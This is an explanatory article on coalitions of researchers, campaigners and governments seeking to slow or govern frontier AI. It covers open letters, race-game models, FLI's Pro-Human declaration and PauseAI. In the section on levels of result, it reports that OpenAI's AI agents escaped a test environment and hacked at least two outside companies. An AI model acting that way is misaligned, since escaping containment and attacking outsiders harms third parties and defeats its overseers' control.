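# Coalitions of researchers, advocates and policymakers to slow or govern frontier AI

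## Why slowing or governing AI takes a coalition

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, company staff, legislators and governments have formed alliances to slow or govern it. Many fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because they think humans could lose control of it. Others worry about more immediate dangers, such as AI systems that break into computer networks.

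Researchers, advocates and policymakers each lack the power to slow or govern frontier AI alone. According to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), companies more than states now control the computing power, the leading models and the direction of research. Governments could take back some of that control, but the US and China treat AI as a contest for supremacy, and middle powers such as the UK are counting on it for economic growth. Legislators can write rules but have little electoral reason to. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that policymakers hear good arguments about extinction risk but face no bloc of voters who care about it. The post is a fundraising appeal, so PauseAI has an interest in this diagnosis. The founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations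 on four continents, likewise argue that no single organisation can redirect AI development.

### What the coalitions ask for

The mildest demand is that companies tell the public or a regulator how they test their models and what goes wrong. Chatham House found that existing AI governance efforts mostly go no further than transparency, risk classification and voluntary restraint.

Mandatory testing goes further, especially if a government can act on the results. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed outside tests for every model above a set threshold of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Under the plan, described in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a state could block or reverse the release of a model that assessors judge too risky in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that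 could speed up the other three. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also called for mandatory testing and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping them entirely. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. They do not ask for a stop or even a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They leave open when the tools should be used.

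A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable systems. In 2023, the signatories of a well-known open letter asked for a six-month pause. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a conditional pause, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops certain research, and other developers stop too once they are notified.

The most restrictive option is prohibition, a legal ban on building superintelligence. The ban can be permanent or last until stated conditions are met. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, drafted an international agreement for a conditional ban. It would restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of research while letting people keep the AI applications they already have.

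These demands need very different amounts of cooperation. One state can pass a disclosure law for the companies that operate there, and the law does some good even if no other state copies it. But if only one company pauses, the only effect may be that a competitor takes the lead.

### A race between two companies

The difficulty can be modeled precisely as a game in which companies A and B each choose whether to race or to pace. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

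| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI companies of 2026, whose employees cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down by itself.

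If a regulator imposes a penalty *p* on any company that races, racing brings 4 − *p* against a pacing rival, while pacing brings 3. Against a racing rival, racing brings 1 − *p* and pacing brings 0. Pacing is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of customers, chips or access to a market, but the company has to expect it. A fine of 10 with a 5 per cent chance of being imposed lowers the expected payoff from racing by only 0.5, so racing is still the better choice. This is one reason why so many proposals emphasize verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

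The game also changes if both companies come to believe that winning the race alone could end in disaster. Suppose they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. If its rival paces, a company now gets 3 for pacing and 2 for racing. If its rival races, it still gets 0 for pacing and 1 for racing. Each company now prefers to pace if the other does. Both pacing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3*q* for pacing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing, so A should pace when *q* is above one half.

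A coalition can try to change companies' incentives or their beliefs. Changing incentives usually takes a law, and a national law binds only the companies that nation can regulate. A hold-out, meaning a company or state that stays outside an agreement, can profit from everyone else's restraint. Changing beliefs needs no enforcement, but a company that fears the danger must also think its rival fears it, or it will keep racing to avoid being the only one to slow down. In practice the two approaches overlap, because legislators who don't believe in the danger are unlikely to vote for penalties.

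The game leaves out that there are more than two companies, that they face the same choice repeatedly, and that states are players too. The dangerous version also makes racing look rather too attractive, because it keeps the payoff at 1 when both companies race. If danger pushed that payoff below 0 as well, pacing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

### The 2022 debate on whether to ask for a slowdown

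Few of the people most worried about AI campaigned for a slowdown before 2023. Scott Alexander (2022) explained why in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, comparing AI safety to a world in which Greenpeace and Exxon go to the same parties. People with safety concerns had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the largest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

Alexander's main worry was that a campaign to shame AI companies would slow the ones capable of shame and give the lead to firms that cared less. He illustrated this with made-up dates, asking whether one would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, and admitted that a thirty-year gap might change the answer. Regulation could slow all American companies at once, but not Chinese ones. If safety researchers openly opposed the companies, they might also lose the money and access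 to the newest models that the companies gave them. They might alienate other AI researchers too, most of whom liked AI research and were neutral or friendly towards safety researchers.

The same essay includes an early sketch of a coalition. Alexander imagined an alliance of campaigners for algorithmic fairness, anti-technology conservatives, trade unions and civil libertarians, or else a bargain with the big companies, which might welcome rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but had no good answer when policy researchers asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe.

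Four months later, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answered this essay and similar objections in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She first argued that restraint is not extreme, because societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human cloning has barely advanced anywhere, and countries did not need an explicit agreement to avoid it. Grace argued that coordination often comes from shared information or stigma, without a treaty.

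Grace then questioned whether AI is an arms race. In Grace's game, two players own ten units each. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Grace added a chance that building destroys everything both players own. Your expected payoffs are as follows.

| | No chance of destruction | 50 per cent chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
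| Only you build | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no chance of destruction, you should build regardless of what your rival does. If destruction is certain, you should never build, even if your rival does. At 50 per cent, you want to match your rival, as in the dangerous version of the two-company game. Grace considered only these three cases, but with the same payoffs, the game is an arms race below a 45 per cent chance of destruction, each player wants to match the other between 45 and 90 per cent, and nobody should build above 90 per cent.

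Those boundaries are a problem for the argument, because the toy payoffs still favour building at the odds researchers give. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Grace defends the argument on the grounds that the payoffs are invented and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of a research project. That is fair, but the argument then depends on how heavily a company or a government weighs extinction. At a 5 per cent risk, a player whose rival abstains would prefer to abstain too only if it counted extinction as a loss of more than 170 units, compared with 10 for defeat by a rival.

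In another of Grace's models, choosing safety over racing makes sense even when the risk of doom is low. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Grace supposed that an AI with the wrong goals had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and that the rival spent nothing on safety. The best choice was still to put everything into safety and give up any hope of winning, because making the rival's AI safer was worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace thought these models were flawed too, and concluded only that the case for racing is far from obvious.

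Grace responded to the worry about losing friends in the companies by arguing that most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, so asking them for caution is hardly a betrayal, and that plenty of people outside the safety community could do the asking. Grace left some objections undecided, such as the possibility that safety work may be more useful on more advanced systems, in which case it would be better to save the delay for later. Overall, the essay tentatively supported slowing AI.

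Alexander's warnings about Facebook and China correspond to the payoff of 0 for slowing alone in the two-company game. They are much weaker as arguments against a slowdown that also binds rivals. The July 2026 statement gives both writers some support for their views on the companies' staff. Many of the people whose goodwill Alexander wanted to protect have now asked for a means of slowing down, roughly as Grace expected, though they did so after almost four more years of racing.

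The objection about China has lasted longest. Chatham House notes that opponents of a slowdown or moratorium often cite US competition with China. Alexander has since argued that safety rules, at least, would do little to weaken the US position. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, another blogger's reply, his argument is that the US has about ten times China's compute and that safety regulation adds at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. This argument supports regulation, but a pause would set the US back much more. Safety organisations have also been slow to change their habits, and in 2026 *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* still found almost no major one that had worked on activism or on building coalitions.

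### "Coalition of the willing"

A coalition of the willing is a group that acts together on a shared aim without waiting for everyone concerned to agree. The phrase comes from international politics. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at MIT, wrote in 1971 of the need for willing nations to support peacekeeping goals that the United Nations had endorsed. President George W. Bush made the phrase famous in November 2002 when he promised to lead such a coalition to disarm Iraq, and the White House listed 46 members the following March. Many people still associate it with the Iraq War. Since March 2025 the phrase has also referred to the countries, now about 40, that have pledged to help secure Ukraine after a ceasefire.

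Writers on AI have mostly discussed the idea in other terms. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) uses the model of a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta set aside their quarrel to fight Persia, as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists did their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI wants the US and China to treat superintelligence as a threat of that kind. Such an alliance exists to defeat a threat and ends when the threat does, whereas a defence pact such as NATO exists to deter one. MIRI concedes that the danger from AI may not be clear, external or possible to defeat. The possible lack of clarity matters most, because Sparta already knew about the Persians, while the US and China would have to be persuaded that the danger is real. In terms of the two-company game, MIRI is relying almost entirely on a change of beliefs.

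Others would start with whichever countries are ready. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that France, the UK and the EU, "or any willing nations", form an early coalition with open membership and use it to shift opinion in resistant states. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a programme to coordinate countries other than the US and China. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 took a similar approach. OpenAI had urged the US to lead an international coalition on AI standards a day before the Dutch government published that call, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*.

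The main disagreement is over whether the US and China, the two leading powers, have to be founding members. A coalition without them can form sooner, but the companies it most needs to restrain are outside its territory, and it can penalise them only if it controls something they want, such as customers or parts for chips. Chatham House takes a middle position in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), arguing that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to lead on guardrails, but needs the support of the US and China.

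### Four levels of result

These coalitions differ so much that comparing them requires a common measure. Their results fall into four levels, and a coalition deserves credit for a result only where evidence connects its work to it.

1. Public attention. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement put the idea of a slowdown into Fortune and Axios within days.
2. A public commitment. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments connected with a proposed slowdown, which experts assess in Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A company can drop a commitment without breaking any law.
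3. A binding rule. Amodei's plan would reach this level if a legislature enacted it, because a state could then keep a dangerous model off the market whether or not its maker agreed.
4. A measured change in how AI is developed, such as a training run that a company stops or delays. OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026, by the account that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave to reporters. The cause was a security breach, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, so no coalition can take the credit.

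## Open letters, from the 2023 pause letter to the call for a ban

An open letter is one of the least demanding kinds of coalition. Signatories only lend their names, so people who would never work together can appear on the same list. Four such statements between March 2023 and March 2026 show how the people asking for limits on AI, and their demands, changed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from new technology since 2014, organised three of them. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised the other, the Statement on AI Risk.

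### The pause letter

FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI suggested using the amount of compute in a training run to judge which models were more powerful. The signatories' reasons included AI-generated propaganda, mass automation of jobs and the possibility that society would lose control of the technology. They also wanted independent audits, tracking of large concentrations of compute, and public funding for safety research.

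More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 pause letter. The best-known signatories were mostly researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and technology executives, such as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No pause followed. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about what to pause, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If that was true, OpenAI could have promised a six-month pause with little change to its plans, but it did not. Bill Gates declined to sign because he did not think that asking one group to pause would solve the problem, an objection that reflects the worry that others would carry on. A year later, FLI observed that the companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure for training even larger models.

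Some critics thought the letter didn't go far enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wanted an indefinite pause because he thought it might take decades to work out how to make advanced AI safe. Others thought the letter focused on the wrong danger. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, called it sensationalist and objected that it dwelt on a science-fiction future when AI was already doing harm.

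The letter won public attention. Journalists also credited it with making governments treat AI as more urgent, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out in the previous four months, so governments might well have taken notice anyway. The blogger Zvi argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that some of the attention did harm, because opponents have spent years using the letter to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as though all such people wanted an immediate pause. Zvi declined to sign in 2023 but was glad that the letter existed, and now calls that a mistake.

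### A sentence that company leaders would sign

The Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to a single sentence because more people would agree to that than to a long letter. The signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They did not ask for a pause, a law or any other specific action.

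Hundreds of people signed the extinction statement, including more than 100 professors of AI. Some of the people the pause letter had asked to stop also signed, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, but none of Meta's leaders signed. Gates, who had declined to sign the pause letter, signed the statement.

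Governments responded encouragingly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary said that the US had to deal with AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Some sceptics suspected the executives of seeking publicity, or of hoping for regulations that they could shape to suit themselves. Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies.

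Signing looks a little like making a public commitment, but the executives promised nothing that anyone could check, so the statement too belongs at the level of public attention. It did show each company that its rivals' leaders also professed to see a risk of extinction. But in the two-company game, a shared fear is not enough unless each company also expects the other to pace, and the signatories said nothing about that.

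### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released its next statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

The proposed ban went further than the pause letter because it had no end date and could last forever if scientists or the public never agreed to lift it. It was also narrower, since it left existing models alone and covered only superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. Zvi, who signed, pointed out that anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years off should expect the ban to have almost no effect until then.

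A legislator would struggle to turn the statement into a rule without first settling what it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, instead says "most cognitive tasks", and a ban with that threshold would take effect much sooner. The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. In the release, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president at the time, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

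The statement had 32,214 signatures when Zvi wrote about it and almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. By July 2026 it had 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine in ten came in the first ten days, which looks more like a burst of publicity than a growing movement.

The kinds of people who signed mattered more than the number. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who had also signed the one-sentence statement. But the list now included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Religious signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and the conservative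 broadcaster Glenn Beck signed too. Fortune (2025) described their inclusion as FLI's attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

FLI released a national poll with the statement. It found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, and the 64 per cent figure is a much better guide to support for the ban.

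Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the statement as a "Stop AI" letter. Within a year, legislators in both the British Parliament and the US Congress had introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further than the statement because Sanders wants a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The statement may have made such bills easier to propose, but there is no direct evidence that it led to either. No government has enacted a ban, and the statement too has reached only the first level.

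### The New Orleans meeting and its declaration

FLI's next statement came out of a closed meeting in New Orleans, probably held from 26 to 28 January 2026. Those dates appear at the top of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and on the website FLI made for the meeting. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, the original report for The Verge, put the meeting in "early January", which is probably a slip, with "90 or so" people in a Marriott hotel. The attendance figure is about right. The website has biographies of about 100 people, including a dozen who work for FLI and half a dozen from the studio that helped to run the event, which leaves just over 80 guests. The names stop at the letter T, so there may have been a few more, though a biography doesn't prove that someone attended.

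The guests came from organisations that rarely meet. The list included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Bannon's programme *War Room*, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and parents campaigning for online safety after the deaths of their children were also there. Other guests had wanted a slowdown for years, including Katja Grace and the heads of MIRI and PauseAI US.

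FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because companies had dominated other events through their size and money. In 2017, by contrast, FLI had won the endorsement of Altman, Musk and Hassabis for a set of AI principles it wrote at a conference in Asilomar, California. Anthony Aguirre, who now runs FLI, said that the US government had been the one body able to restrain such people, but was now backing them. FLI had given up on persuading the companies' leaders and was trying to organise everybody else.

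It published the declaration, which has 33 principles, on 4 March 2026. One principle repeats the 2025 statement's call for a conditional prohibition of superintelligence almost word for word, but the condition is now consensus that it "can be done" safely, rather than that it "will be done" safely. The new wording is a little weaker, because scientists might agree that safe superintelligence is possible long before they trust anyone's plan to build it. The other principles are more familiar, and include labels on AI-generated content, off-switches, legal liability for developers, protection for children against emotionally manipulative chatbots, and a refusal to grant AI systems legal personhood.

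The unions that signed included the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America also signed. According to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, more than 100 individuals had endorsed the declaration on the day it came out. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, according to the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The AI industry had no part in writing the declaration, but one of the 908 is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

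That is far fewer people than signed the 2025 statement, but organisations have members, staff and lobbyists, which makes them more useful to a campaign than individual signatories. But their signatures are weaker evidence of support for a ban, because signatories of the declaration only "agree with the spirit" of its principles. A church could sign because of the clauses on children without having a view on superintelligence. The declaration has brought its cause attention and allies, but there is no sign that any company has changed its plans because of it.

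In July 2026 the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates that ended with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, inspired by Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which made no specific demand in 2023, now collects signatures for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's page, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, features YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined.

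### How FLI brought left and right together

The declaration took months of private persuasion. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union had talked with Tegmark at length. She helped draft the text, although she could not go to New Orleans. FLI had tested the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan, and drafted the principles over several workshops before asking the group to ratify them. It also employs people to work with particular constituencies, including a moral theologian for religious groups and a coalition builder for unions.

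The guests in New Orleans did not know who else was coming until they walked in. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for *War Room*, was surprised by how quickly they agreed that AI should not control lethal weapons on its own or exploit children's emotional attachment for profit. He compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people oppose whatever their party. Even the least popular principle had the support of 94 per cent of those present. This helped unity, but a text that nearly everyone there could accept was bound to leave out the hard questions, such as who would enforce a prohibition and what would happen to a country that ignored it.

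Weingarten said her federation could press for child safety by itself, but politicians would be more nervous if it came with other unions, churches and people from the opposing party. Such a coalition is one answer to PauseAI's complaint that no bloc of voters cares about extinction, because its members can care about something else as long as they support the same measures.

FLI's polling lends this some support. In a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe, and 73 per cent wanted protection for children from manipulative AI. But agreement in a poll doesn't show how much an issue matters to voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human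 relationships. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The two findings are compatible, because people can believe in that danger and still vote on concerns such as jobs.

As a charity, FLI may not endorse candidates, so it has had to use the alliance to apply pressure in other ways. It set aside up to $8 million for advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Aguirre also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Lara Galinsky, who is also on the New Orleans list.

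### Where the members disagree

The differences became public in September 2026, when FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington for several hundred people. Sanders and Bannon both spoke in favour of restraint. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and wanted Trump to use executive power. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips.

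These plans are hard to combine. A treaty needs China's consent, while a chip ban aims to hold China back without it. The US could offer chips in exchange for a treaty, but cutting them off first would leave it with less to offer and give China more reason to doubt US intentions. Bannon's preference for executive action is also hard to reconcile with the declaration he signed, under which major decisions about AI's role in society require democratic support and not "unilateral corporate or government decree".

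The unions have different reservations. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplementary statement on the day of the declaration, supporting its spirit but insisting that work must be central to any debate on AI. It wants stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It also warns against treating AI adoption as inevitable and stresses the technology's limits. FLI argues for a ban because machines may soon outperform everyone, so the two organisations also disagree about how capable AI is likely to become.

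Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, interviewed speakers before the assembly and found that others had more immediate aims. Weingarten praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. FLI had kept companies out of the New Orleans meeting, but one of its main allies was willing to bargain with them. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children online and would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange. One member of the alliance could easily oppose another's bill on those grounds.

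### Can people with different worries share a coalition?

Gideon Futerman, who worked on solar geoengineering, made an early case for a broad alliance in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. Most people who worried about AI then belonged to one of two hostile camps. The "AI safety" camp feared that future systems would escape human control. The "AI ethics" camp, which included Gebru, cared about present harms such as biased software, and many in it regarded talk of extinction as a distraction.

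Futerman argued that the two camps disagreed about the science but had the same political problem. AI can only do harm if somebody builds it and gives it power over something, and a few companies were making those decisions with no oversight. This is true whether language models are nearly superintelligent or are "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without understanding them. Even a stupid system would be dangerous if it controlled nuclear weapons. Both camps should therefore want to slow or halt research on more general systems, reduce the hype and put the companies under public scrutiny. Futerman thought such an alliance could win, since smaller and poorer coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade.

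Futerman argued that rules on the use of AI would not be enough for people worried about biased software, because research brings companies money and influence, which make harmful uses more likely later. This is a fair argument for restraining the companies in general, but a much weaker one for the ban in the 2025 statement, which would leave every biased system now in use in place. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics updated that November, still lists the camps as separate factions, alongside two kinds of populist.

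Opponents of broad alliances sometimes call them conflationary, meaning that the members agree on a phrase because each understands it differently. "Keeping humans in charge", the first heading of the declaration, is a good example. FLI takes it to rule out superintelligence for now, while a union may think of workers' control over the software they use, and a parent may think of a chatbot talking to a child. All of them can sign, but a bill has to specify which systems it covers and what their makers must do, and some members will then find that they have been supporting something other than what they had in mind. The alliance may then break up, or its best organised members may steer it towards their own concerns.

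Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, made a version of this argument against the 2025 statement. He said that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Enforcing it would require policing AI development worldwide, and he thought a global body with that much power would be worse than the problem. He objected most to the wording about proving safety first, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. MIRI's draft agreement, which limits training and research, gives some idea of the details he had in mind, and it is not obvious that Bannon or the teachers' union would sign it.

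Zvi collected several replies. Scott Alexander, who in 2022 had explained why so few people campaigned for a slowdown, defended vague statements as a way to create common knowledge. People learn that others share their view, and that the others know it too, and can then work out a plan together. Tegmark said campaigners were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Another respondent noted that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without setting up an all-powerful authority.

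The exchange also showed how hard it is to please everyone with careful wording. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the conditions were meant as a concession to people like Ball. Zvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent.

Alexander's defence seems right but incomplete. Nobody expects a petition to contain a statute, and a legislator who sees both Bannon and Rice on a list learns that the subject is safe to raise. But common knowledge that people oppose superintelligence doesn't help when a vote comes unless it is also common knowledge that they would accept the same law.

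Some people in AI safety have the more basic objection that a broad alliance makes the problem harder to explain. They favour drastic measures, such as an international pause or strict limits on private ownership of AI chips. They think politicians will adopt these only if they understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human and do not know how to control it. Talking about chatbots and data centres may win allies, they argue, but it won't convey that. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes almost the opposite position, suggesting that safety researchers raised the alarm too early, before they had a popular coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action.

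A little evidence supports the fear that a coalition will drift towards whatever is easiest to enact. Five days after the declaration, FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with the organization on AI harms. The plan was to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This may well help families, but it does nothing about superintelligence. FLI might answer that it never had to choose between the two, and that a governor who has worked with it once may listen again.

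Allies can also limit the risk by keeping their demands separate. PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with the present harms of AI (Transformer covered the alliance in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). PauseAI's British organisers kept their own sign-up page and list of demands, so anyone who joined through them knew they were marching to slow down frontier AI.

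## PauseAI and the protest movement

PauseAI is an international network of campaigners, most of them volunteers, who want governments to halt the development of more capable AI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. At first it was little more than a chat server with a weekly call, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that month. By October the group and its allies were planning protests in seven places in six countries, advertised in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*.

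### Demands, structure and money

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for frontier AI development to stop worldwide until it can continue safely and with democratic oversight. This halt has no fixed end date, so it is closer to the conditional prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence than to the six months of the pause letter. It would also take effect sooner than that prohibition, because it would stop the next training run and not only the last step to superintelligence. PauseAI wants a binding treaty to impose the halt, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it, but generally leaves the drafting to policy groups such as MIRI.

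Until December 2025, a loose group of about twenty people led PauseAI, with different members attending each meeting. A small paid team then took over under Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years. National groups in more than fifteen countries now form a federation in which each runs its own campaigns but adopts a common message and code of conduct. The central organisation can revoke a group's right to use the name. The groups differ a lot in strength. France has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and Germany had 15 local groups by November 2026, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Some other countries have only a few active volunteers.

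PauseAI US, founded by Holly Elmore, does not belong to the federation. It raises its own money and cooperates with the other PauseAI groups only informally. PauseAI mentioned the separation in a single line of its 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Some readers found that inadequate, since each group's actions affect the reputation of both. The separation also leaves the federation without an American branch. It has no branch in China or elsewhere in Asia either, so it is absent from the two countries whose companies build nearly all frontier AI.

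PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 in total by the middle of 2026, and expected its money to run out in October. A donation then gave it about two more months. It wanted $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to hire more organisers and expand into Asia, and $3.5 million to run paid campaigns and put senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU. PauseAI estimates that ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators, has about ten times its budget.

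### From volunteers to a treaty

PauseAI's plan begins with recruitment. It expects each organiser to train others, who then start their own groups. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a first event with someone in a new city, travels there to help with leaflets, and then brings the new group into a monthly call. The approach draws on research into earlier movements. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in 1964 to register Black voters in Mississippi. All of them believed in the cause. The main difference was that those who went, unlike those who pulled out, knew other participants and had organised before. On this evidence, a poll showing that most people fear AI is a poor guide to protest turnout.

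PauseAI's protests are meant to show politicians how many people care, and how much. They also attract journalists and new members. PauseAI follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, so it tries to keep its marches peaceful, respectable and focused on one demand.

Volunteers also write to their representatives and ask for meetings. PauseAI has built a tool called Activoice that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. PauseAI also argues that politicians care more about the effort people put into writing than about how well they write. By that reasoning, an email written with Activoice should persuade a politician less than one that took longer to write.

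Enough pressure in enough countries should eventually produce a treaty. PauseAI thinks a treaty has five conditions:

- a public mandate that politicians can see
- agreement among experts and other elites that a pause is right
- political will in several major powers
- a technical plan that is ready to use
- the ability to turn a crisis into political action before attention fades

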